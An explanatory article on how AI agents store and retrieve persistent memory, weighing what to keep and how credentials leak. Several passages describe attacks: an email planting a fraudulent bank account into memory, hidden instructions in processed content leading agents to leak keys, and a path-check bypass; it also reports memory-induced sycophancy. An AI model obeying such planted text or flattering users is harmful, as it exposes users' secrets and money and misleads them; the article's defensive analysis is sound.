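# What AI agents should and should not keep in persistent memory and retrieval stores

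## How an agent's persistent memory works

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by using tools, for example to read email, query databases or run code, and acting on the results. Early chatbots kept nothing between conversations, but many agents now save information in one session and use it in later ones. This saved information is their persistent memory. ChatGPT gained such a feature in April 2024, and coding agents keep notes on the projects they work on. Persistent memory saves users from having to repeat the same information in every session. But mistakes, secrets and other people's private information can also stay in memory after a conversation ends, and can affect what the agent does weeks later.

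An office assistant handling a supplier's invoice for a user might come across four pieces of information. The user mentions that she prefers morning meetings. She pastes in an API key, which works like a password between programs, so that the assistant can access the accounting system. A calendar entry shows that the colleague who normally approves invoices is on medical leave. The supplier's email includes a request to send future payments to a new bank account. Any of these may remain stored after the session ends.

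### Weights, context window and persistent memory

A language model has two places for information even without a memory system. Its weights are the numbers adjusted in training, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Its context window is the text it can read at one time, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and tool output. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) expresses the difference as P(X | θ, C), the probability that the model produces output X given its lasting state θ (the weights and any other durable adjustment) and its context C. Training changes θ, while a saved note changes only C. When the assistant "remembers" the morning meetings, software has added a sentence to its context, and the model itself is unchanged.

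Persistent memory is a store outside both the context window and the model's weights. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) argues that a larger context window does not replace it, because a long enough history overflows any window and models use distant text less reliably even when it fits. Keeping the store outside the weights also makes it easier to govern. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, rates external memory as the strongest kind for tracing where information came from, setting permissions and logging deletions, and memory inside the model as the weakest for auditing and deletion. Anyone with access can delete a line from a memory file, while removing a fact from the weights may require retraining.

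Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is closely related to persistent memory. A RAG system looks up passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the context. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes RAG, which typically reads from a fixed collection, from a memory system, which also adds, revises and deletes entries. Some products combine the two. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. With a connected mailbox, the supplier's line about the bank account could turn up in a later conversation even if nothing had written it to memory.

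### What entries contain

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world ("the user prefers morning meetings"). Experience memory holds records of what the agent did and how it turned out ("the accounting system rejected the invoice until I added the order number"). Procedural memory holds steps to follow next time ("to pay an invoice from this supplier, do the following"). A procedure influences the agent's actions more than a fact does, because the agent loads it and follows it.

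Entries can also change type. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1. The three records of these events become one general fact, that the user prefers the day before the month. Procedures have recently taken the form of "skills", which are text files that people can read. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) points out that different agents and models can share them. A skill that the office assistant writes about invoices may therefore reach other agents in the company.

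### Four forms of storage

Plain text files are the simplest form of persistent memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a folder of notes for each project, with an index file named MEMORY.md and separate files for topics such as debugging. Users can read, edit or delete all of it, as Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains. A file can also record where its notes came from. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), which tests agents that answer questions about digital building models, includes a version of file memory whose notes point to the original messages.

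Chhikara and colleagues' Mem0 system instead has a language model extract short facts from a conversation. It stores each fact in a vector index along with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the fact's meaning. The index is a database that finds the entries whose embeddings are closest to that of a query.

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) adds structure to memory by linking notes. Each note contains the original content, a timestamp, keywords, tags, a description that the model writes, an embedding and links to other notes. When a new note arrives, the system finds its nearest neighbors and uses the model to choose which of them to link. The model may also rewrite the keywords, tags and description of the older notes, so an entry can change long after the session that produced it.

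A graph stores things (the supplier, the colleague) as nodes and the relations between them ("has bank account", "approves invoices for") as edges. Readers of logs and summaries must work out these relations and any contradictions among them, whereas a graph makes them explicit, as *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. This matters when a question needs a complete answer. *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (2026) found that a vector store containing all the relevant facts still could not list a full set or establish that something was absent, because a search returns only the top-ranked results. On such questions about a public software project, its graph scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both completeness and accuracy, compared with 0.34 for ordinary document retrieval. "What do you have on my colleague?" also needs a complete answer,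 but the benchmark did not include questions about people.

No form of memory is best for every task. Zhou and colleagues tested 12 memory systems on 11 datasets and found that graphs handled changing facts best, while systems that combined several forms were best at answering questions about conversations. They also found that every step of summarizing or extracting loses information.

### One cycle of writing and reading

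Whatever the form, memory runs as a loop. In a simplified version of Du's notation:

M' = U(M, session)

retrieved entries = R(M', query)

M is the store before a session, and M' is the store after it. The update function, U, handles every change to the store, whether adding, merging, correcting or deleting entries. The retrieval function, R, takes the current question or task and returns the entries that go into the context window. The agent acts on these entries, its actions become part of the next session, and U runs again on the result. Du warns that because of this loop, one bad write can contaminate the store for many steps.

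Mem0 illustrates how a system can update an agent's memory. After each exchange, a language model reads the user's message, the reply, a running summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages, and produces a list of candidate facts. For each candidate, the system fetches the ten most similar entries already in the store. The model then picks one of four operations: add the fact as a new entry, update an existing entry with it, delete an entry that it contradicts, or do nothing. For example, if the candidate is "The user prefers morning meetings" and the store has no equivalent entry, the model adds it.

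For R, most systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

Here q is the query's embedding and e is an entry's embedding. The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

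Suppose the user asks, "When should I call the supplier?", and the query's embedding is (2, 2, 1). The entry about morning meetings has the embedding (2, 1, 2), and an entry with the supplier's bank account has (−1, 2, 2). All three embeddings have length 3, because the squares of each one's components add up to 9.

- Morning meetings: (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89.
- Bank account: (2×(−1) + 2×2 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 4/9, or about 0.44.

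The system ranks the entries and returns the top k, a number the developer sets. Xu and colleagues mostly use ten. With k = 1, the model receives only the meeting preference. With k = 2, it also receives the bank account, only because that entry ranks second. A ranking has no minimum score unless someone adds one, as Chhikara and colleagues do in the graph version of Mem0.

The stored text most similar to a query is also not always the most useful. In Du's example, answering "Why did that crash?" requires a log from two sessions ago, not the sentence that most resembles the question. Some systems therefore have the model rewrite the query before searching.

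### Loading everything or searching

Some agents load saved memory without searching for it. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, whichever is less, into every session, and opens topic files only when it needs them. According to Dash and colleagues, Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, adds a snapshot of its saved memory to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's first message) at the start of each session. They contrast it with OpenClaw, another personal agent, which retrieves memory by calling a search tool, though OpenClaw's *Memory Overview* also describes a MEMORY.md file that loads at the start of direct-message sessions.

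An entry that loads every time is hard to miss, but it takes up room in the context even when it is irrelevant. The assistant would have the colleague's medical leave in its context while drafting a speech. Search keeps the context short, but somebody or something has to start it. In the small evaluation in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents with memory tools and a well-filled store almost never used the tools on their own. When the surrounding software automatically inserted the same entries at a relevant cue, they arrived every time. Where an entry is stored and how it is delivered can therefore matter as much as whether it exists.

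### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues sort the ways into memory by two questions: what sets off the write, and who decides what it contains.

| Write channel | What triggers the write | Who decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to save something, in text that the agent reads | The author of the request; the agent saves what it specifies |
| Standing policy | New content that seems to fit a general rule in the system prompt, such as "save important information" | The model, which judges the content against the rule |
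| Compaction | A system event, such as a full context window or the end of a session | The model, which follows a prompt for summarizing the history |
| Experience to procedure | Something about the work itself: a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user, a success | The model, which judges that the steps are worth reusing |

Explicit instruction is a direct write, and the other three are inferred. Writes are classified by their trigger rather than their result, so a user's request to turn the day's work into a skill counts as an explicit instruction even though it produces a procedure. The instruction can also come from someone other than the user. A model processes its whole context as one stream of text and may follow a "remember this" in a web page or an email, which is one reason attacks succeed at different rates on different channels.

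Products have been moving from direct to inferred writes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's original saved memories relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 the company added a background process called dreaming, which builds a picture of the user from many past chats without any request. Its 2026 memory system is based on that process. Dreaming does not fit neatly into any of the four channels, but it is perhaps closest to compaction, since the software starts it and the model decides what it produces. Most systems only prompt models to make such decisions, but researchers have also begun to train models to make them.

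The main purpose of compaction is to shorten a history that the agent is still working from. It adds to persistent memory only when the system saves the summary, or notes made alongside it, for later sessions. OpenClaw, for example, runs an automatic save before it compacts. It is hard to predict which details will survive compaction. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, the summaries lost all the planted facts at the first compaction.

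### How the four invoice items reach the store

The morning preference would be stored in the most ordinary way, with the model following a standing policy to recognize a lasting preference and write it down as a one-line fact. The user could also say "remember that", or the agent could infer the preference from several meetings that she moved. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes a file-based system in which the fact would sit in an index and link to the dated event it came from. If that day's work also produced a procedure for invoices, the event record would link to the procedure too.

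The API key could enter memory through every channel. The user may ask the assistant to keep it for next month. The model may save it without being asked, as useful information about the accounting system. A summary may reproduce the command that contained it, and a new procedure for paying invoices may include it in a step. The key can also remain in a saved trace, the full record of what an agent read and did, without anyone selecting it. *REM* (2026), a study of experience memory for coding agents, notes that traces capture credentials and personal data.

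A colleague's medical leave is likely to come up as an explanation for something else. If an assistant needs to know who approves invoices this month, it would naturally save the note "send approvals to the deputy while the colleague is on medical leave". In a graph, the leave might become an edge from the colleague to a leave of absence. When the colleague returns, the graph version of Mem0 would mark that edge as invalid but keep it, so the system can still reason about the past.

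A standing policy is enough for the agent to save the new bank account, because the line reads like a business fact about a supplier. If the email says "please update your records", the model may treat it as an explicit instruction. Mem0's delete operation removes memories that new information contradicts. The new number would contradict the old one, so the update could remove the earlier account from the store. A procedure for paying this supplier could then contain the new number as a fixed step.

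Compaction could combine all four into one entry: "Paid the supplier's invoice through the accounting system (key included). Deputy approved, colleague on medical leave. Future payments go to the new account. User prefers mornings." Nothing in that entry distinguishes the user's own words from a line in an outsider's email.

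## What makes information worth storing

The assistant could save all four invoice items without anyone judging whether they deserve a place in memory. A simple way to judge is to weigh what an entry is likely to do for people against what it is likely to cost them. The agent should store an item if

p(use) × benefit > p(harm) × damage + clutter

Here p(use) is the chance that the entry helps with a later task, and the benefit is how much it helps. Similarly, p(harm) is the chance that the entry causes a problem, perhaps because it is out of date or turns up in the wrong task. The damage is how bad that problem would be, including for people other than the user, such as the colleague on medical leave. Clutter is the burden every entry adds by taking up room in the context window and competing with other entries in searches.

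### Comparing storage with the alternatives

This rule only compares storing an item with losing it, but an agent usually has other options. It can save a reference to where the information is kept, or use the item for the current session and then drop it. When a later task needs the information, the agent can fetch it again or ask the user.

The meeting preference shows why these options matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance the assistant will need the preference over the next year, and that having it would save the user ten minutes of moving meetings. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance she changes her mind or the assistant applies the preference where it shouldn't, which would waste 20 minutes of her time. Clutter wastes one more minute in either case. The expected saving is 9 minutes and the expected loss is 3, so the preference passes the test by 6 minutes.

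Now suppose her calendar has a setting for preferred meeting hours. The assistant could save the setting's location and check the setting before each booking.

| Option | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Clutter | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store the preference | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 | 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Save a reference to the calendar setting | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 | 0.5 | 7.2 |
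| Work it out again from past meetings | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Ask her each time | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Use it in this session only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking something up or asking about it takes time, so these options save less than the full ten minutes. The reference is still better than the stored preference, because the setting stays current when she changes it. If the calendar has no such setting, storing the preference is the best choice.

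The answer also depends on how stable the preference is. If the chance of harm from storing it were 20%, storage would be worth only 4.0 minutes, less than asking her each time. Under the simple rule, the agent would still store the preference at any chance of harm below 40%. Comparing storage with the alternatives matters even more for the API key, because storing a reference to the key can offer nearly the same benefit with far less exposure.

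### Decisions over time

Each write also changes the store that later searches draw on, which a one-off calculation ignores. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Heuristics*, therefore treat memory management as a series of decisions under uncertainty. At step t, the system observes a state S_t, which covers the current message, a summary of the history and information about the store. It chooses an action A_t, meaning what to read, add and delete. New information W_{t+1} then arrives, such as the user's next request, which the system could not have known when it chose. The aim is to maximize

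E[ Σ γ^t C(S_t, A_t, W_{t+1}) | S_0 ]

where C is the contribution of each step. C might reward success at the task and subtract a penalty for a growing store. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight, and E is the expected value given the starting state S_0.

In this framework, one component proposes additions and another proposes deletions. Each proposal includes an estimate of its long-term value and of how uncertain that value is. A third component chooses among the proposals and can block the very uncertain ones, especially deletions, which may be irreversible. The uncertainty estimate helps distinguish entries of low value from entries of unknown value. An entry that no task has used for six months could be either, and a rule that deletes old entries would treat both the same way.

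Sun and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that the estimates are hard to get. If a system deletes a constraint at step 0 and makes a mistake at step 100, there is very little to link the mistake to the deletion. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small controller that learns during use which memory operation to choose, including doing nothing. With GPT-4.1-mini, it raised average success across six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points over an existing memory system with fixed settings. But it credits each task's result only to decisions made during that task, so a clean-up gets no credit for helping later tasks.

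### Scoring candidate entries

A-MAC, short for Adaptive Memory Admission Control, is much closer to something that a developer could install. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, give each candidate entry m a score:

S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T

The five factors each run from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. The system admits the candidate if its score reaches a threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold by trying many combinations on conversations labeled to show what was worth keeping.

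- Utility (U) is a language model's rating of how likely the item is to be useful later.
- Confidence (C) measures how closely the item's wording matches the conversation, using the longest sequence of words that the two share.
- Novelty (N) is 1 minus the item's highest cosine similarity to any existing entry.
- Recency (R) is exp(−0.01τ), where τ is the number of hours since someone mentioned the item. It halves about every 69 hours, so something from a week ago scores 0.19.
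- The type prior (T) comes from handwritten rules that favor lasting information, such as preferences, over passing states.

On 225 test candidates from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, A-MAC admitted 97.2% of the items worth keeping, but only 41.7% of what it admitted was worth keeping. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.583, compared with 0.541 for A-MEM. Being selective helped modestly. During tuning, F1 rose from 0.529 with a threshold low enough to keep every worthwhile item to 0.571 with the best threshold. The type of information mattered most. Removing the type prior lowered F1 by 0.107, while removing any other factor lowered it by at most 0.028.

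These factors measure the benefit in the rule and some of the clutter, but not the damage. The API key would probably score well, since it is useful, new, recent and an exact copy of what the user typed. The supplier's new bank account could score well too. The confidence factor checks whether the words appeared in the conversation, not whether they are true. A developer who used A-MAC would need a separate check for damage.

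### How agents repeat stored errors

The best evidence for selective storage comes from agents that save completed tasks and use them as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested one that answers questions about health records by writing code, one that plans a car's path and one that detects attacks on networked devices. Each began with 100 or 180 examples and followed one of four write policies. The table gives success rates in percent.

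| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Attack detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing in all three cases, though the difference was negligible for attack detection. Xiong and colleagues trace this to a tendency they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. A good example therefore leads to more good work, but the agent also copies mistakes, and if it saves the result, the mistake becomes an example for later tasks. To test this, the researchers kept the driving agent's retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own solutions in them with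 correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and when the agent saved everything, the gap between the two versions widened as it completed more tasks.

However, selection depends on the judge's accuracy. The strictest policy used the correct answers, which an agent rarely has in practice. With a language model as the judge, the driving agent did worse than with no additions. Pruning examples with a poor track record helped when the judge knew the answers, but with a language model as the judge, it cut the attack detector's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) also found that checking memories as they were written let most bad entries through. When a Qwen model ran the most thorough check, it admitted 76.9% of the 78 memories that the conversation history contradicted or did not support.

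Newer work extends the finding from stored examples to the lessons that agents draw from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistaken rule could return after it is deleted. The agent follows the rule, the record of that task contains the resulting mistake, and the agent later infers a similar rule from the record. Their evidence for this full cycle is only correlational, but they directly compared saving such guidance with using it for one task and then discarding it. Discarding it was better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

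This is a point in favor of session-only use, at least for rules that an agent has inferred. It isn't an argument for storing nothing, because the agents kept the raw records of their tasks in both versions. Stored skills can also help. In a small test on 30 tasks, Wang and colleagues found that correct skills raised success from 23% to 40%, while incorrect ones lowered it to 20%. The invoice assistant might do best to keep the record of what happened and work out the steps again next month.

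### True entries that do damage

Even a true and innocuous memory can make an answer worse, so checking entries for accuracy would not prevent all the harm. PersistBench, a benchmark from February 2026, tests for two versions of this problem. In cross-domain leakage, a memory about one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model goes along with the user's stored beliefs or self-image when it should answer objectively.

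*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 200 test cases for leakage, 200 for sycophancy and 100 in which the model ought to use its memory. Each case consists of a question and 4 to 16 memories, which go in the model's system prompt. A language model generated the cases, and a search procedure kept developing the ones that made models fail. The researchers then tried the best candidates on other models, and people checked every case for realism. In the main test, another language model graded the answers of 18 models. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy case three times and failed the case if any answer was bad.

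The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, at 4% and 59%, and three models failed every sycophancy case. Memories about education were especially likely to distort answers about health. Another common failure was to apply the user's traits to someone else in a similar situation.

These rates do not measure how often memory goes wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for hard cases and counted the worst of three answers, both of which raise the rates. But the memories clearly contributed to the failures. Leakage failures fell by a factor of between 2 and 12 when the researchers swapped the memories for ones from other cases. Removing the memories also reduced sycophancy substantially, though some remained.

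Showing the model fewer memories can prevent some failures but cause others. In one experiment, Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only the memories whose similarity to the question passed a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut average leakage failures from 50% to 0% and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But failures in cases where memory should have helped rose from 20% to 97%, because the filter also removed nearly all the useful memories.

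Even accurate memories that are relevant to the question can make answers worse. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng et al., 2026) selected cases from three benchmarks in which all the memories were accurate and relevant. Accuracy fell from 96.0% without memories to 77.3% with them. Of the answers that had been correct, 19.4% became wrong, and each of these followed the memory. In one example, the user is a cardiologist. Her profession is a good reason to explain a new treatment guideline in technical language, but not to agree with her choice of treatment when the patient's own results favor another. So the probability that a memory does harm depends on the later task as well as on the entry, and nobody knows that task when the agent decides what to store.

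Storing a user's false beliefs can make an agent more sycophantic. In *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), placing a memory of a user's mistaken belief before factual questions raised one model's rate of sycophantic answers from 24.3% to 52.3%. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that one memory system, Zep, produced less sycophancy if the assistant had challenged the user's misconception in the original conversation. On moral questions, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. An entry such as "the user believes X, and I disagreed" is therefore safer than one that records only "X".

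### How much to keep

The case for storing generously starts with continuity, since an agent that forgets a project's constraints will break them or make the user repeat them. It is also hard to predict which details will matter. An early instruction such as "use type hints everywhere" may look minor, and a summary can easily turn it into "the user prefers type hints", which drops the word "everywhere". *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses this loss with a result from information theory:

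I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

A summary can never contain more information about the answer to a future question than the original text does, and whoever writes the summary does not know what the question will be.

In a controlled experiment, *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) compared two versions of a memory system that differed only in what they stored. One stored exact pieces of the conversation, and the other stored facts, decisions and events that a language model had extracted. The system answered 43.9% of LoCoMo questions correctly with exact text and 28.0% with extracted entries. On a second benchmark, the scores were 67.4% and 45.4%. Extraction did much better on artificial conversations whose planted facts matched its categories, so it seems to reduce accuracy when nobody has foreseen what will matter. However, the system was worse at declining questions it could not answer when it stored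 exact text.

Better search cannot fully recover what is lost when a system replaces a conversation with facts or summaries. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) used the correct answers to pick the best entries from each store. Two systems that kept the original conversation scored about 57.5%, close to the 61.6% achieved with the relevant original sessions. Systems that had replaced the conversation fell much further behind.

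Besides the errors and misplaced memories described above, clutter is a reason to store little. In *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested a store with 10 correct facts and 40 misleading ones. A model that used the whole store answered 13.3% of questions correctly. After a filter based mainly on source reputation cut the store to about 13 facts, the model answered every question correctly. The test was easy for the filter because all of the correct facts, and none of the misleading ones, came from reputable sources. The gain was smaller on Wikipedia material, from 85.2% to 98.1%.

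An's experiment concerns the form of an entry, while Xiong and colleagues' concerns which entries are good enough to keep, so the results conflict less than they seem to. An agent can be strict about what it saves and still save the exact words, and it can keep summaries alongside the originals. *Eywa* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps both, using extracted facts as an index to the source so that it can correct a bad extraction later.

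Storing information can also cause irreversible harm, which weakens the argument from irreversible loss. An assistant that forgets the meeting preference can ask again, but deleting a stored API key will not undo a leak. The experiments that favor generous storage measure correct answers about past conversations, with no penalty for exposing a secret or a colleague's illness.

Zahn and Chana suggest moving low-scoring entries to an archive outside the normal search, from which the system can restore them if they turn out to matter. This suits an old project decision or a preference that might return. It is much less suitable for an API key or a record of someone's medical leave, because the archive would be another place that stores them.

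## Passwords, API keys and other credentials

A credential is information that a computer system accepts as proof of who is making a request, such as a password, an API key, a private key or a token that a service issues after a login. Unlike a private fact, such as a colleague's medical leave, a credential lets whoever obtains it act, and it can be replaced if it leaks. Anyone who gets a company's accounting key can read its invoices and perhaps pay them, because the accounting system accepts the key from whoever sends it. But the company can cancel the key and issue a new one, which makes every old copy useless.

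The assistant will need access to the accounting system again next month, but it can have that access without ever storing the key in its memory.

### Where a pasted key goes

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces the leak of an API key through five stages. First, someone introduces the key, for example by pasting it into a chat. Software then copies it into other places, such as logs and memory stores. Later, a trigger such as a malicious instruction in an email or an ordinary mistake by the model leads to its disclosure or misuse. The key then authorizes whatever its permissions allow. If it is long-lived, it also keeps working outside the agent and the session in which the user shared it.

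Most of the copies come from the second stage. The accounting key could end up in all of these places:

| Place | How the key gets there |
|---|---|
| Context window | The user pastes it into the chat |
| Conversation history | The software saves the transcript |
| Tool log | A command or an error message includes it |
| Summary | Compaction repeats the command |
| Memory file or procedure | The model saves it as a useful fact or a step |
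| Vector index | The system stores the entry's text and an embedding, which may itself reveal some of the text |
| Backup | A routine job copies the whole folder |

The model can affect only some of these copies. The surrounding software saves the transcript, the log and the backup whatever the model does, so telling the model "don't remember this key" does not delete them. For example, transcripts from Anthropic's hosted agents remain until someone deletes them, according to the company's *Authenticate with vaults*.

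### Leaks from agent skills

The most detailed measurements of credential leaks in agents come from published skills, not memory stores. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated environment containing traceable fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with a malicious instruction hidden in the content it processed. They then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and found that 520, or 3.1% of the original sample, leaked credentials. They classed 437 of these as careless and 83 as malicious.

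Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the issues in the carelessly written skills (1,007 of 1,371). For example, a developer adds a line that prints a login token to check that the login works, then forgets to remove it. In ordinary software, the token would appear only on a screen or in a log. But agent software puts printed output into the model's context, where a later question or a hidden instruction can lead the model to reveal it.

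Chen and colleagues also report that 89.6% of leaked credentials were immediately exploitable. That figure is the share of skills, not credentials: 466 of the 520 skills leaked a credential while running, and the other 54 only had one written into their published files. The leaks described as immediately exploitable were not equally easy to exploit. In 68 skills, credentials went to a server an attacker controlled. In 394, the most common case, they went into printed output, and an attacker would still have to extract them. The 54 skills outside the 89.6% may be the easiest to exploit, since anyone can read a published file.

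These percentages don't measure how often memory stores contain credentials, because developers publish skills for strangers to install, while an agent usually writes memory for its own later use. But printed output enters the model's context the same way in both cases, and from there a key can reach memory through any of the write channels. The study also found that after developers removed credentials from their original projects, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of those projects.

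### Thefts of agent files

Hudson Rock, a cybersecurity company, found that malware had stolen configuration and memory files from a computer running OpenClaw, an AI agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an information-stealing program that has been around since 2018. The malware took a token for connecting to the agent, the private key that identifies the user's device, and MEMORY.md. It found the files by searching for certain file types and folder names, and had no feature designed for AI agents.

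The credentials Hudson Rock described were in configuration files. Hudson Rock expected the memory files to contain private messages and calendar events, but did not report finding keys in them. Still, the malware took both kinds of file together, so it would also have taken any key saved in MEMORY.md. This was only one infection, so it can't show how common such thefts are.

Flaws in memory software can also expose these files. Vulners' *Claude SDK for Python has Insecure Default File Permissions* describes a version of Anthropic's memory tool that let other users of the same computer read the files it created. NVD's *CVE-2026-34451 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a faulty check in the TypeScript version. The check was meant to keep the model inside its memory folder, but a hidden instruction could lead the model to supply a file path that got past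 it. Version 0.81.0 does not have this flaw.

### Saving a reference instead of the key

The assistant has to be able to use the accounting key, but it doesn't have to know it. It can save a reference while the key itself stays in a vault, a protected store outside the agent. In a typical design, this works as follows:

1. The user enters the key in the vault, not in the chat.
2. The assistant saves a reference in memory: "For invoices, use the accounting connection."
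3. At the start of a session, the software gives the assistant a placeholder, a meaningless string that stands where the key would normally be.
4. The assistant writes a request to the accounting system and includes the placeholder.
5. A proxy, a program that handles outgoing requests, checks the destination. If the key is allowed there, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.
6. The accounting system responds, and the assistant receives the result.

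When the agent's memory holds only the name of a connection and the key never enters the model's context, the model cannot save the key, summarize it or repeat it to an attacker. A thief who copies the memory folder gets only the connection's name.

Anthropic offers a vault like this for its hosted agents, and Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that does the same job on the user's computer. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system whose designers adopted a proxy after an audit found keys scattered across startup scripts, settings files and project folders. The cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead makes secrets available only while the environment is being set up, then removes them.

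Anthropic lets developers list the hosts that may receive a key from a vault, and strongly recommends doing so. Developers can also restrict the key to a request's headers, where most services expect it. That is safer than allowing it in the body, which often contains text the agent has been working with. By default, the proxy fills in the key in both places.

Some services don't work with placeholders. If a program has to calculate a signature from the key, the signature will be wrong because the program has only the placeholder. Other services exchange the key for a temporary session token and return the token in the response. Anthropic warns that this token reaches the agent's environment unredacted, so the agent could save it to memory. The company advises developers to make the exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault.

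### Testing a vault

Kenney and colleagues tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic AI, in September 2026. All 16 of their security checks gave the expected result. In the main test, the agent's code made a successful request to GitHub without containing a key. The researchers then searched for keys in places an attacker might look, including 20 environment variables (settings that programs can read), 12 common file locations and the headers of the agent's own request, and found none. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and no key came back. When the code sent a request to OpenAI's API, which was not the key's destination, the API rejected it for lacking credentials.

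A second connection, to a provider of economic data, failed because the vault sent the key in a header and the provider expected it elsewhere in the request. No key leaked, but a vault still needs correct settings for each service.

These results are good evidence that the basic mechanism works, but 16 checks on one company's product are not enough to estimate how often it fails. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, for example, where a website forwards a request to a different address. A vault is also an attractive target because it keeps many keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident at the AI platform Hugging Face, which detected unauthorized access to stored secrets and advised users to replace their keys.

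The larger limitation is that an agent can misuse a key without seeing it. Suppose the assistant believes the supplier's email about the new bank account and asks the accounting system to send a payment there. The request goes to the right host, so the proxy adds the key, as designed, and the money goes to the attacker. Kenney and colleagues estimated that, on a scale from 1 to 25, their vault lowered the risk score for pasted secrets from 25 to 4, but the score for connections with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgments, not measurements.

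### Limiting what a key can do

A company can limit this kind of misuse by giving the assistant a key with narrow permissions. If the assistant only needs to check whether invoices have arrived, a read-only key is enough. If it also prepares payments, the key could allow it to create drafts that the deputy has to approve. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and human approval for transfers, deletions and other serious actions.

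The proxy can also restrict requests, which helps when a service offers only keys with full access. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, a guide to the company's software for running agents, explains how to restrict requests by web address and type of action. For example, an agent allowed to send "delete" requests to GitHub could delete whole repositories.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage from theft. Suppose the assistant saves a credential by mistake on March 1 and a thief copies the memory folder on March 22. A token that expired after an hour would be useless by then, but an API key with no expiry date would still work. Many services issue a short-lived access token with a longer-lived refresh token that can be used to get new ones. The refresh token therefore needs as much protection as an API key, and saving it in memory would defeat the purpose of the short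 expiry.

Long-lived credentials are still common. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, reports that such credentials make up about 60% of the policy violations it counted.

### Scanning before a write

A vault doesn't protect a key that the user pastes into the chat, so AI companies also try to keep keys out of memory. *Memories*, OpenAI's guide to Codex's memory feature, tells users, "Don't store secrets in memories." Codex removes secrets from the memory fields it generates, but OpenAI still advises users to review the files before sharing them. Anthropic's *Memory tool* notes that Claude "usually refuses" to save sensitive information, and advises developers who want stronger protection to add a check that removes it before anything is saved.

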